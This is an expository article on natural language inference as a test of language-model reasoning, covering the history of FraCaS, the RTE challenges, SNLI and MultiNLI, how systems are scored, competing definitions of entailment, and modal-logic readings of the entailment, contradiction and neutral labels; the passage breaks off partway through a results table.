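# Natural language inference as a test of language-model reasoning: what the entailment, contradiction and neutral labels measure and where they fail

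## The task, its three labels and the case for using it to test reasoning

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in computational linguistics. A system reads two short texts, first a premise and then a hypothesis, and picks the label that describes how they are related. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means that it is false given the premise, and neutral means that the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers disagree about how strictly to interpret "given". The task is also known by its older name, recognising textual entailment (RTE). Since the 1990s, researchers have used it to test whether computer programs understand language and can reason with it.

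Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators one premise with an example of each label. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors", because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick.

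The order of the two texts matters. If the premise is "There are animals outdoors", the hypothesis "Two dogs are running through a field" is neutral, since the animals could be cows. The FraCaS suite, the oldest of the well-known test sets, includes two items that differ only in the order of their texts. When the premise is "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" and the hypothesis is that an Irishman won a Nobel prize, the official answer is "Yes". In the reverse order, the answer is "Don't know", because the prize might have been for physics.

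### From FraCaS to RTE-4

Cooper, Crouch and colleagues published the suite in *Using the Framework* (1996), a report from a European project on computational semantics. Each problem has one or more premises, a yes-or-no question and an answer that the linguists supplied themselves. The sections cover constructions that semanticists find hard, including quantifiers such as "every" and "few", plurals, pronouns, ellipsis, comparatives and tense. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later put the 346 problems into machine-readable form and rewrote the questions as declarative sentences, giving them the now usual premise-and-hypothesis format. By MacCartney's count, 180 answers are "Yes", 94 "Don't know" and 31 "No". The other 41 are more complicated. For example, given that few great tenors are poor, the answer to whether there are great tenors who are poor is "Not many".

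Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) note in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that the three-way choice is as old as the suite, but it took another twelve years to become standard. A series of public competitions with a more practical aim came in between. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) describes the first, held in 2005. It starts from the fact that one meaning can be worded in many ways, which question answering, information extraction and summarisation all have to handle. A program that answers "Who painted 'The Scream'?" must recognise that a news sentence about "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch" contains the answer. Researchers in each area were building their own solutions, and a shared abstract task would let them compare methods.

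The first RTE challenge had two labels, True for "entails" and False for "does not entail". Annotators collected pairs mostly from news text, and a second judge labelled each pair without seeing where it came from. The two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers threw out the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs because they looked controversial, which left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing.

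Two labels don't separate hypotheses that the text contradicts from those it leaves open, a distinction most readers would want to keep. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) includes an example of each. One text reports that lower food prices pushed British inflation down, which contradicts the hypothesis "Food prices are on the increase." Another reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa. This leaves open the hypothesis "Four boy scouts were killed by a tornado," since the dead might include adults. The 2005 rules would label both pairs False.

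RTE-4, the 2008 challenge, made the three-way decision its main task, with the labels entailment, contradiction and unknown. The aim was to push systems to make finer distinctions about what a reader can and cannot learn from a text, according to *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track* (2008), the announcement by NIST, the US standards institute. The year before, when the three-way task was optional, only about 10% of the test set were contradictions, as Voorhees reports in *Contradictions and Justifications*. In RTE-4, 15% of the 1,000 pairs were contradictions, 50% were entailments and 35% were unknown.

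### How crowdworkers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

A thousand pairs are enough to test a system but far too few to train a neural network. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, has 570,152 pairs. They reached that size by paying people to write the hypotheses.

Each job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, began with a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers saw the caption but not the photo, so that the words alone would have to justify the label. They were told to use "only the caption and what you know about the world" to write three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the hypotheses for entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively.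 About 2,500 workers took part, and the labels came out balanced because each job required all three captions. Using captions also tied both sentences to a single scene, which made it easier to assume that they described the same event.

Roughly a tenth of the pairs, including every pair in the development and test sets, then went through a second stage, in which four more workers each chose a label. Together with the label the pair's author intended, this made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Bowman and colleagues found some random guessing in an early batch, deleted it, and from then on used a closed group of about 30 trusted workers. Most training pairs did not go through this stage, so their only label is the author's.

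All five votes agreed on only 58.3% of the validated pairs, though some label reached a majority on 98%. Individual votes matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, and the gold label matched the author's own label in 91.2% of cases. For "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three annotators voted neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The organisers of the RTE challenges discarded pairs on which the judges disagreed, whereas SNLI keeps nearly all of them and uses the majority label. A test score on SNLI therefore includes many pairs on which one or two of the five votes went against the gold label.

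SNLI's other weakness was its subject matter. Captions describe what one can see, so they rarely contain words like "should", "yesterday" or "believe". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017; final version 2018) built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) to fix this, and described it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They kept the procedure and the scale, with 433,000 pairs, but replaced the captions with sentences from ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction, articles from the magazine Slate and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Modal verbs such as "can" and "should" occur in 28% of the development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI. Negation occurs in 31%, compared with 5%, and verbs of belief in 19%, compared with under 1%.

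A sentence from a government report does not describe a photo, so the prompts also had to change. Workers now read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect "about the situation or event in the line." Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt to suit the different genres. They expected workers to agree less on abstract material, but 58.2% of pairs had a unanimous gold label and 88.7% of individual votes matched the gold label. These figures are almost exactly the same as SNLI's.

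MultiNLI also splits its test set in two. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test pairs come from those five and the "mismatched" pairs from the other five, so the mismatched score measures how well a system handles kinds of text it has not trained on. The difference was small for the models of the time. ESIM, then among the best, scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The move away from captions lowered scores much more, since ESIM had reached 86.7% on SNLI when it trained on SNLI. Captions were also hard for a model that had not trained on them. After training on MultiNLI alone, ESIM scored only 60.7% on SNLI's test pairs.

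### Why inference should reveal understanding

The argument for the test starts from the view in linguistic semantics that what one can infer from a sentence depends on what the sentence means. Somebody who knows the meaning should therefore be able to tell what follows. In 1996, Cooper and colleagues went further, calling the ability to infer "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence rather than just a sign of it. They concluded that inference tasks are the best way to test a language system's grasp of meaning. *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, by Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, describes understanding a sentence as knowing both what follows from it and what it follows from.

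Bowman and colleagues hold that nearly every question about meaning in language reduces to a question of entailment or contradiction in context. Anyone who doubts whether a system has understood something can therefore write a premise and hypothesis to test it. To test whether a system can recognise that a sprinter is a runner, they can make that the only difference between the two sentences. A pair can also test whether a system keeps track of who did what to whom. One SNLI premise describes a man in padded arm protection "being bitten by a German shepherd dog", and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog." All the models that Bowman and colleagues trained in 2015 labelled this an entailment. The words mostly overlap, and the models evidently failed to distinguish who bit whom.

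NLI is also a convenient test. Translation, dialogue and question answering require understanding too, but Williams and colleagues point out that each also requires something else, such as producing a long structured output or retrieving items from memory. When a translation system fails, it is hard to tell which part failed. An NLI system only has to choose a label, so in their view the only difficulty left is working out what the sentences mean. Scoring is simple because the label either matches the gold label or does not. The same test can be used on a logic-based parser and a neural network, since it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Haruta and colleagues (2022) call NLI a black-box evaluation for this reason.

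If understanding brings the ability to infer, then a system that gets simple inferences wrong has not understood, and the man-bites-dog pair is good evidence of that. Concluding that a system understands because its labels are right requires a further premise, that nothing except understanding would produce them. Cooper and colleagues already saw a version of this problem. They included inferences that fail because a suite in which every answer is "Yes" would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". For these, a system that answers "Don't know" must distinguish a conclusion that has no proof from one whose proof it has not yet found. No procedure can do this in every case, because natural language can express at least as much as first-order logic, which is undecidable. Yet people see at once that countless sentences do not follow, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that this ability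 matters as much as the ability to see that something does follow.

They were also modest about what their own items could show. Drawing a conclusion from one or two relevant sentences should perhaps "not be counted for very much", they wrote, whereas finding the same conclusion in a substantial text, where most sentences are irrelevant, is quite a different thing. The later datasets moved further from that harder task. In FraCaS, 154 of the 346 problems have more than one premise, and some of these need a short chain of steps. One gives three premises: every European has the right to live in Europe, every European is a person, and every person with that right can travel freely within Europe. The reader has to combine them to conclude that every European can travel freely. SNLI and MultiNLI always supply a single premise, usually one sentence long. If reaching the label takes several steps,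 the reader has to supply the links from their own knowledge, and nobody can check those links in the text. This is a considerable weakness in a test of reasoning, as opposed to a test of sentence understanding.

Captions also narrow the range because they describe individual photographs, which leaves little place for the general statements that are a staple of logic textbooks. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues ask, for example, what image could go with the caption "all men are human".

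### How researchers score a system

There are two common ways to test a system on NLI. The older one uses a fine-tuned encoder, a fairly small neural network trained on large amounts of text and then further trained on labelled NLI pairs. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the best-known encoder, describes the method. The premise and hypothesis enter the network as one sequence, with a special marker token at the front. Self-attention lets the network use every word in the sequence when it represents each word, so its representation of the hypothesis takes the premise into account. Many earlier models turned each sentence into a vector separately and compared the two only at the end.

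What comes out is a vector for each token. The classifier uses only the one for the marker, which serves as a summary of the whole pair. Call it $h$. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, a small final layer turns $h$ into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

For NLI, the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ produce three numbers from $h$, one for each label. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the total. The label with the highest probability is the system's answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) builds a version for SNLI in which only the output layer starts from scratch. Training adjusts everything else from the values that the encoder learned earlier.

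With a large language model, researchers often skip the training. They write a prompt that contains the premise, the hypothesis, an instruction and the permitted answers, sometimes with a few solved examples. To get the model's answer, they either look for the label in its written reply or take whichever of the three label words the model gives the highest probability. The second method always yields a usable answer but requires access to the probabilities. The test pairs are the same as for encoders. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of large language models on NLI, uses the 10,000 development pairs of SNLI and the MultiNLI validation pairs that have a gold label.

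A wrong answer can mean different things under the two methods. An encoder trained on half a million SNLI pairs has had ample opportunity to learn how SNLI's annotators use the word "contradiction". A prompted model has only the instruction and perhaps some examples, so it may interpret both sentences correctly and still apply the labels differently from the annotators. There is early evidence that such conventions matter. When Bowman and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained network on SICK, another dataset with the same three labels, its accuracy was 46.7%. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which they thought might be because the two projects had explained the task to annotators slightly differently. After further training on SICK, the same network reached 80.8%.

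The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of pairs on which the system's label matches the gold label. Guessing evenly at random among the three labels gives an accuracy of about 33%. Always choosing the most common label does slightly better on SNLI and MultiNLI, because their labels are not perfectly balanced, and much better on the older test sets.

| Test set | Answers | Accuracy from always giving the most common answer |
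|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | yes, no, don't know, other | 52% |
| First RTE challenge (2005) | true, false | 50% |
| RTE-4 (2008) | entailment, contradiction, unknown | 50% |
| SNLI (2015) | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (2018) | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |

The three-way systems at RTE-4 averaged 50.65%, barely above the 50% that a program would have scored by answering "entailment" every time. The best entry reached 68.5%. On SNLI and MultiNLI, one-third is a fair baseline for blind guessing, but a system can beat it by exploiting clues that the writers left in their hypotheses.

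A score of 100% is not a clear upper limit for SNLI, because individual annotators do not always agree with the gold label, which is decided by majority vote. A single annotator's vote matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, and even this figure is slightly inflated because that vote helped decide the label. In the Stanford NLP Group's results table in *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, systems built on fine-tuned encoders rose from 91.3% in 2019 to 93.1% in 2021, so they predicted the majority vote more accurately than individual annotators did.

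## Two standards for entailment: what must be true and what a reader would infer

A pair's label can depend on how strictly entailment is defined. In the strict logical sense, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis cannot be false while the premise is true. A looser standard also accepts what an ordinary reader would infer from the premise, using knowledge of the world and of what the writer probably meant. The two standards agree on many pairs, but where they differ, a system can be marked wrong for applying a reasonable standard that the annotators did not use.

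### One premise, three notions of entailment

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, define two strict notions of entailment. Formal entailment depends only on the form of the sentences. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because, whatever name and adjectives replace "Tom", "tall" and "thin", the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. Semantic entailment keeps the meanings of the words fixed and requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible world where the premise is true. "Tom is tall and thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" because of what "thin" means, but does not formally entail it, since the inference fails if "rich" replaces "thin".

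The looser notion is usually called textual entailment. Under the most widely cited definition, which Ido Dagan and three co-authors gave in 2009, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. The table below applies all three notions to the premise "Tom is tall and thin".

| Hypothesis | Formal | Semantic | What a reader would infer |
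|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is tall | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Tom is not overweight | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| Tom is male | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Tom is overweight | neutral | contradiction | contradiction |
| Tom is a woman | neutral | neutral | contradiction |
| Tom plays basketball | neutral | neutral | neutral |

Readers infer that Tom is male from how English speakers name their children. The meaning of the premise doesn't guarantee it, because parents could name a daughter Tom.

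Semantic entailment accepts everything that formal entailment accepts and more, but readers reject some inferences that logic accepts. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) collects examples. The premise that Oswego both is and isn't the capital of New York strictly implies "El Paso is the capital of Texas", because a contradictory premise can never be true while the hypothesis is false. No reader would say that one follows from the other. In a more ordinary case, from the guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge, a report that 30 people died in a train accident does not entail "27 people died in a train accident". Thirty deaths include 27, but readers presumably take "27" to mean exactly 27.

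Korman and colleagues' mathematical example matters most for a test of reasoning. The standard axioms of set theory imply that every whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes. Yet someone who asked a search engine whether this was true and got back a list of the axioms would not learn the answer. The proof consists of small steps that a reader would each accept, so Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is not transitive: A can entail B, and B can entail C, without A entailing C. By the reader's standard, a system that found the whole proof would still be wrong to label the axioms and the theorem "entailment". A dataset that follows this standard consistently can therefore test only short inferences.

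### Entailment as a rise in probability

If readers settle for what is likely, one option is to define entailment by likelihood. Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), in *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, proposed that a text $t$ probabilistically entails a hypothesis $h$ if it raises the probability that $h$ is true:

$$P(h \text{ is true} \mid t) > P(h \text{ is true})$$

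A text saying that John was born in France makes "John speaks French" much more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since his family may have moved to Ohio when he was a month old. The probability on the left also works as a confidence score, which search and question-answering systems can use to rank candidate passages. Glickman and colleagues applied the idea to a narrower task, estimating whether a text entails the individual concepts in a hypothesis. They treated each vocabulary word as a category and trained a simple classifier, naive Bayes, without labelled pairs.

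A rise in probability is far too weak to define the entailment label, though. Korman and colleagues give the premise "John entered a million-ticket raffle", which can be paired with the hypothesis "John won the raffle". Suppose that John could hold only one ticket and that, before reading the premise, a reader thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that he had entered. The probability that John won was then 1 in 100 million. The premise raises it a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, but nobody would call this entailment, because John still almost certainly lost.

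The definition also has trouble with direction. If "given $t$" means "given that $t$ is true", the inequality is equivalent to

$$P(h \text{ and } t) > P(h)\,P(t)$$

and here $h$ and $t$ can change places. Whenever the premise makes the hypothesis more likely, the hypothesis makes the premise more likely too. "There are animals outdoors" slightly raises the probability that two dogs are running through a field, so the definition would give "entailment" in both directions for a pair that should be neutral in one of them.

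An obvious fix is to require a high probability as well as a rise, which is roughly what "most probably true" does in the 2009 definition. Korman and colleagues use the raffle example to object to this too. Given that John entered, the probability of "John lost the raffle" is 999,999 in a million, up from about 1 in 100. In their view, the premise still leaves open who won, because somebody wins and there is no good reason to think it isn't John. A reader may infer that John probably lost, but not that he did lose. Some people won't share this intuition, and an annotator whose instructions accept very probable conclusions could reasonably label the pair an entailment. But for anyone who does share it, no threshold short of certainty will work, because in a large enough raffle the probability of losing exceeds any such threshold.

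### The exchange of 2005 and 2006

In 2005, the linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in *Local Textual Inference: Can It Be Defined or Circumscribed?* that "entailment" was the wrong word for what the first RTE challenge tested. They preferred "textual inference", Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, because the pairs also required systems to recognise implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without asserting them, and to draw on world knowledge. They wanted systems to handle textual inferences, and held that no system could be said to understand language if it failed at them. But they wrote that these systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world".

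One pair from the first challenge illustrates their concern. The text describes the Republic of Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state. The hypothesis is "The national language of Yemen is Arabic", and the official answer is True. But the text never mentions a language, and a sovereign Arab state could have no national language. A system may interpret every word correctly and still answer False because it lacks, or doesn't apply, the assumption that Arab states have Arabic as their national language. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues also complain that some RTE pairs require a great deal of world knowledge that not every speaker has, and that no annotation separates these pairs from the rest.

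Christopher Manning of Stanford granted in the title of a 2006 reply that such inference is hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it". He wanted the standard to be what a human "would be happy to infer from a piece of text". The judges should be "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed" people, not "semanticists or similar academics", and they should use the background knowledge they normally bring to reading.

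The aim behind this was practical. The announcement of Manning's talk that April at Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* presents textual inference as a way to match texts by meaning more accurately than keyword search can. Its example is a sentence saying that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US. A system should conclude that Bush has met Prodi, and also that there are farm subsidies in the US. The sentence asserts the meeting but only presupposes the subsidies. That difference wouldn't matter to someone searching for either fact, who would want to find the sentence in both cases.

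Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. Their main point, summarized in the title, is that one can distinguish the different kinds of inference without throwing any of them away. On that reading, the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Manning has a good case that the Yemen pair belongs in a test of useful language technology, and the linguists have an equally good case that a wrong answer to it is uninformative unless someone has recorded what the inference depends on. A dataset could satisfy both by giving each pair a second label for the kind of inference involved. The Japanese extension of FraCaS already annotates types of inference, so this is feasible at least on a small scale. The large datasets did not do this. SNLI, which Manning co-authored, has one label for each pair and no record of what the label is based on.

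Another way to reconcile the two standards is to write down the assumptions the reader supplies. In *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) made 150 RTE problems precise by having a group of experts find the unstated premises. For the Yemen pair, the missing premise might be that Arabic is the national language of every Arab state, and with that added, the hypothesis follows strictly.

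Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a school mathematics problem about a rectangular field does not formally entail the answer 138, because it leaves out the definition of a rectangle and the formula for its area. The reasoning is still deductive, and the problem is just abbreviated. If most of what readers infer is abbreviated deduction, the strict and loose standards differ mainly in which premises they let the reader add. Even then, people can disagree about whether an added premise is true and whether a reader may assume it.

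### What annotators had to decide

In practice the standard comes from the instructions and from how people followed them.

| Dataset | Wording | Standard it sets |
|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | "Yes", "No" or "Don't know", as judged by linguists | Mostly what must be true |
| RTE-1 (2005) | True even if the inference is "very probable (but not completely certain)" | What is very probably true |
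| RTE-2 (2006) | A human reader "would infer that h is most likely true" | What a reader would infer |
| RTE-3 (2007) | Very probable inferences count, and annotators assume "common world knowledge" | What is very probably true, given common knowledge |
| SNLI (2015) | "Definitely" a true description of the photo, given the caption and world knowledge | What is certain once world knowledge is added |
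| MultiNLI (2018) | "Definitely correct" about the situation or event | What is certain, if workers took the wording literally |

Under the RTE guidelines, which Poliak quotes at length, the hypothesis "must be fully entailed by the text", but very probable inferences also count. These rules are consistent if "fully" means that the text must support every part of the hypothesis, even if that support falls short of proof. In one RTE-2 pair, Shapiro's office is in Century City and the question is whether Shapiro works there. Shapiro might work somewhere else and never go to the office, but the organisers thought this so unlikely that the answer is yes. They also allowed common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO or that a country's president is a citizen of it. But they told annotators to avoid vague examples in which the inference has some probability but not a clearly very high one,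 which kept out many of the pairs that would have shown where "very probable" begins.

Under SNLI's wording, the Shapiro pair would arguably be neutral, because "Shapiro works in Century City" might be true given the premise but is not definitely true. RTE-2 would label the same pair an entailment, even if both sets of annotators understood the sentences the same way. SNLI's "definitely" is stronger than RTE-2's "most likely", but SNLI's workers could also use what they knew about the world, and nobody told them how sure of that knowledge they had to be.

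Telling people to judge only from the text doesn't entirely work. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues asked 46 people, mostly employees of the University of Gothenburg, to judge 15 FraCaS problems using only the information in the sentences. Participants mostly agreed with the official answer when it was "Yes" or "No". Their answers varied most when it was "Don't know", and some answered "Yes" to these problems, possibly because they were adding background knowledge. The study was a small pilot, and most participants' first language was Swedish, but it suggests that ordinary readers depart from the strict standard when deciding between neutral and entailment.

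In *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022) use a distinction from the philosophy of logic to examine how MultiNLI's workers understood "definitely correct". An inference is deductively valid if the form or content of the sentences makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is defeasibly valid if the premises give good grounds for a conclusion that could still be false. For example, "The streets are wet" supports "It has rained" only defeasibly, because a cleaning crew may have wet them.

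Under its instructions, MultiNLI should contain deductive inferences, but Gubelmann and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that it mostly contains defeasible ones. In one pair labelled contradiction, the speaker of the premise insists on having said all along that there are no proofs, and the hypothesis is "I've always had the proof that he did it." Both could be true if the speaker was lying about the proofs, so the label depends on trusting the speaker, as readers normally do. Some premises, such as the question "iuh-huh how about any matching programs", cannot entail anything in the strict sense because questions are neither true nor false.

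This finding rests on qualitative inspection and a few examples, so it doesn't show what proportion of pairs are defeasible. The examples do show that one cannot infer the standard from the instructions alone. Gubelmann and colleagues point out that researchers fine-tune models on SNLI and MultiNLI so often that these datasets largely determine which concept of inference the models acquire. An encoder that has learned from MultiNLI to treat speakers' statements as true may fail a test of strict logic because it learned its training task well.

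### Can a vote decide what follows?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to using the reader's standard, which they call "entailment by democracy", as a test of correct reasoning. If entailment is whatever typical annotators perceive as a consequence, then the labels describe how people infer. That is reasonable for studying everyday language, but it gives no basis for judging an inference right or wrong. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human reasoning, some of which experts make too, so a model could score well by reproducing them.

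The premise "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly" does not entail the hypothesis "Some roses fade quickly", because the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. Many people still accept the argument because they know that its conclusion is true of real roses. If three out of five annotators chose "entailment", that would be the gold label, and a model that correctly answered "neutral" would be marked wrong.

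The best reply is the definition that Korman and colleagues had already proposed in 2018, which replaces what a reader *would* infer with what a reader would be *justified* in inferring from what the text expresses. They proposed it mainly because a text can entail things that hardly any reader would think to infer. For example, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" surely entails that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. The definition also answers much of the objection, because an inference can be unjustified even if most readers make it. Readers may be justified in believing that some roses fade quickly, but not in inferring it from that premise. Under this definition, an annotator's vote is evidence about the right label but can be wrong.

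Korman and colleagues define entailment relative to a group of users, because whether an inference is justified depends on what the reader knows. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that the name and the formula stand for the same compound, but not for most other people. Manning's awake, careful and informed judges are one such group, defined more strictly than the general pool of Mechanical Turk workers.

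Annotators' votes are better evidence for some inferences than for others. Speakers' usage determines what "thin" means, so a large majority of careful speakers can hardly be wrong about whether a thin person can be overweight, but they can easily be wrong about quantifiers or probabilities. Korman and colleagues' definition helps with this only if somebody checks the annotators' reasons, and the validators of SNLI and MultiNLI only chose a label. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, avoids the problem by having models work with formal proofs that a program can check, but this leaves out nearly everything that makes natural language hard.

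The objection may be less serious for SNLI and MultiNLI than it first appears. Gubelmann and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that neither dataset covers quantifiers or strict logical inference, where a majority vote is least trustworthy. But this also limits what a high score can show, because a model can earn one without being tested on many of the inferences where correct reasoning and common opinion differ.

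## The logic of the three labels

Whichever standard a dataset follows, its labels should be consistent with one another. If "Two dogs are running through a field" contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", one would expect the second sentence to contradict the first. Blanck and colleagues call a rule like this, which links the labels of different pairs, a meta-inferential property. Researchers can use such rules to test a model on unlabelled pairs by checking whether its answers agree with one another. But a rule can hold under one definition of the labels and fail under another. Blanck and colleagues complain that earlier studies held models to such rules without making clear what the labels meant or which logic the rules came from.

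### Why the classical "if" leaves no room for neutral

Under the obvious definition, a pair with premise $a$ and hypothesis $b$ is an entailment if "if $a$ then $b$" is true, a contradiction if "if $a$ then not $b$" is true, and neutral if neither is true. Blanck and colleagues found versions of this definition in papers from 2019 and 2024. In classical logic, though, "if $a$ then $b$" is false only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false.

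| $a$ | $b$ | if $a$ then $b$ | if $a$ then not $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

A neutral pair would need "false" in both of the last two columns, and no row has that. Anyone who denies "if $a$ then $b$" has to grant that $b$ is false. Anyone who denies "if $a$ then not $b$" has to grant that $b$ is true. The formula for neutral,

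$$\neg(a \to b) \land \neg(a \to \neg b)$$

is therefore a contradiction, and the label could never apply to anything.

The bottom two rows cause a different problem. If the dogs are asleep, the sentence about the field is false, so it both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. The label should depend on what the sentences mean, not on whether the dogs are asleep.

### Two definitions based on possibility

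The word "definitely" in SNLI's instructions covers every situation the premise could describe, whereas the classical "if" depends only on the actual one. Blanck and colleagues therefore define the labels in modal logic, where $\Box$ means "in every possible situation" and $\Diamond$ means "in at least one possible situation". They compare two definitions. The strict reading uses the strict conditional of the American logician C. I. Lewis. The second, which they call existential import, also requires the premise to be possible, so it is called the possible-premise reading here.

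| Label | Strict reading | Possible-premise reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $\Box(a \to b)$ | $\Diamond a \land \Box(a \to b)$ |
| Contradiction | $\Box(a \to \neg b)$ | $\Diamond a \land \Box(a \to \neg b)$ |
| Neutral | $\Diamond(a \land b) \land \Diamond(a \land \neg b)$ | $\Box\neg a \lor (\Diamond(a \land b) \land \Diamond(a \land \neg b))$ |

On the strict reading, the entailment label has the same form as semantic entailment, meaning that the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. In a contradiction, the hypothesis is false in all of those situations. In a neutral pair, it is true in some of them and false in others. The puppy example in SNLI's instructions is neutral in this sense because the two dogs in the field could be puppies or could be old.

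Blanck and colleagues leave open which situations count as possible. Because annotators may use world knowledge, they think it reasonable to admit only situations that are similar enough to the real world. The same formulas can therefore be used with stricter or looser standards. If people called Tom are male in every admitted situation, then "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is male". But the formulas can't easily accommodate a standard of "very probably true". That would require discarding improbable situations, and in a large raffle, where each ticket is unlikely to win, it would mean discarding every situation in which somebody wins.

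The two readings differ only when the premise is impossible. For example, "The dog is asleep and is not asleep" is true in no situation. On the strict reading, it entails every hypothesis, like the contradictory premise about Oswego. It also contradicts every hypothesis, because no situation makes both the premise and the hypothesis true. On the possible-premise reading, the requirement $\Diamond a$ fails, which rules out entailment and contradiction and leaves neutral. This holds for any hypothesis, so the sentence about the dog would be neutral even to an exact copy of itself.

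Lewis defended the strict result with a short proof. Suppose that the dog is asleep and not asleep. Then it is asleep, so either the dog is asleep or El Paso is the capital of Texas. But the dog is also not asleep, so El Paso is the capital of Texas. Gherardi and Orlandelli (2022), in *Non-Normal Super-Strict Implications*, accept each of these steps. However, they hold that for some uses of "implies", being able to derive a conclusion is not enough, because its truth should depend at least minimally on the truth of the premise. Their super-strict implication has the same formula as entailment on the possible-premise reading.

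With this kind of implication, no sentence can imply both $b$ and not $b$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connexive Logic* lists this as Abelard's First Principle. But impossible sentences no longer imply themselves, and contraposition, the step from "if $a$ then $b$" to "if not $b$ then not $a$", can fail. For example, "Two dogs are running" entails "Every dog is a dog", but "Not every dog is a dog" is impossible and so entails nothing.

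Despite this drawback, the possible-premise reading is practical for NLI datasets, which give each pair one label. It always supplies exactly one, whereas the strict reading supplies two when the premise is impossible. It also suits SNLI, whose premises are captions of real photographs and so describe possible situations if they are accurate. Blanck and colleagues cite a check of 1,000 random pairs from a version of SNLI that found no self-contradictory premise.

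### What happens when a contradiction is reversed

Blanck and colleagues then tried to find out which reading a trained model had learned. They needed pairs that shared a sentence. SNLI has some, because each worker wrote three hypotheses for one caption. To get more, they had a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters write three new hypotheses for each SNLI hypothesis it was given. If $a$ is a caption, $b$ an SNLI hypothesis and $c$ a generated one, the known labels of $(a, b)$ and $(b, c)$ restrict the label of $(a, c)$. They could also swap the two sentences of an SNLI pair.

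They tested a RoBERTa-based encoder that they had trained on SNLI with 75,000 of its pairs replaced by generated ones. For the main results, they kept only the new pairs whose source pairs the model had labelled correctly, so that an error on the source pair could not explain an inconsistency.

| Known labels | New pair | Label the rule requires | Answers that obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ entails $b$, $b$ entails $c$ | $(a, c)$ | entailment (both readings) | 96.8% |
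| $a$ entails $b$, $b$ contradicts $c$ | $(a, c)$ | contradiction (both readings) | 98.3% |
| $a$ contradicts $b$ | $(b, a)$ | contradiction (strict) | 79.5% |
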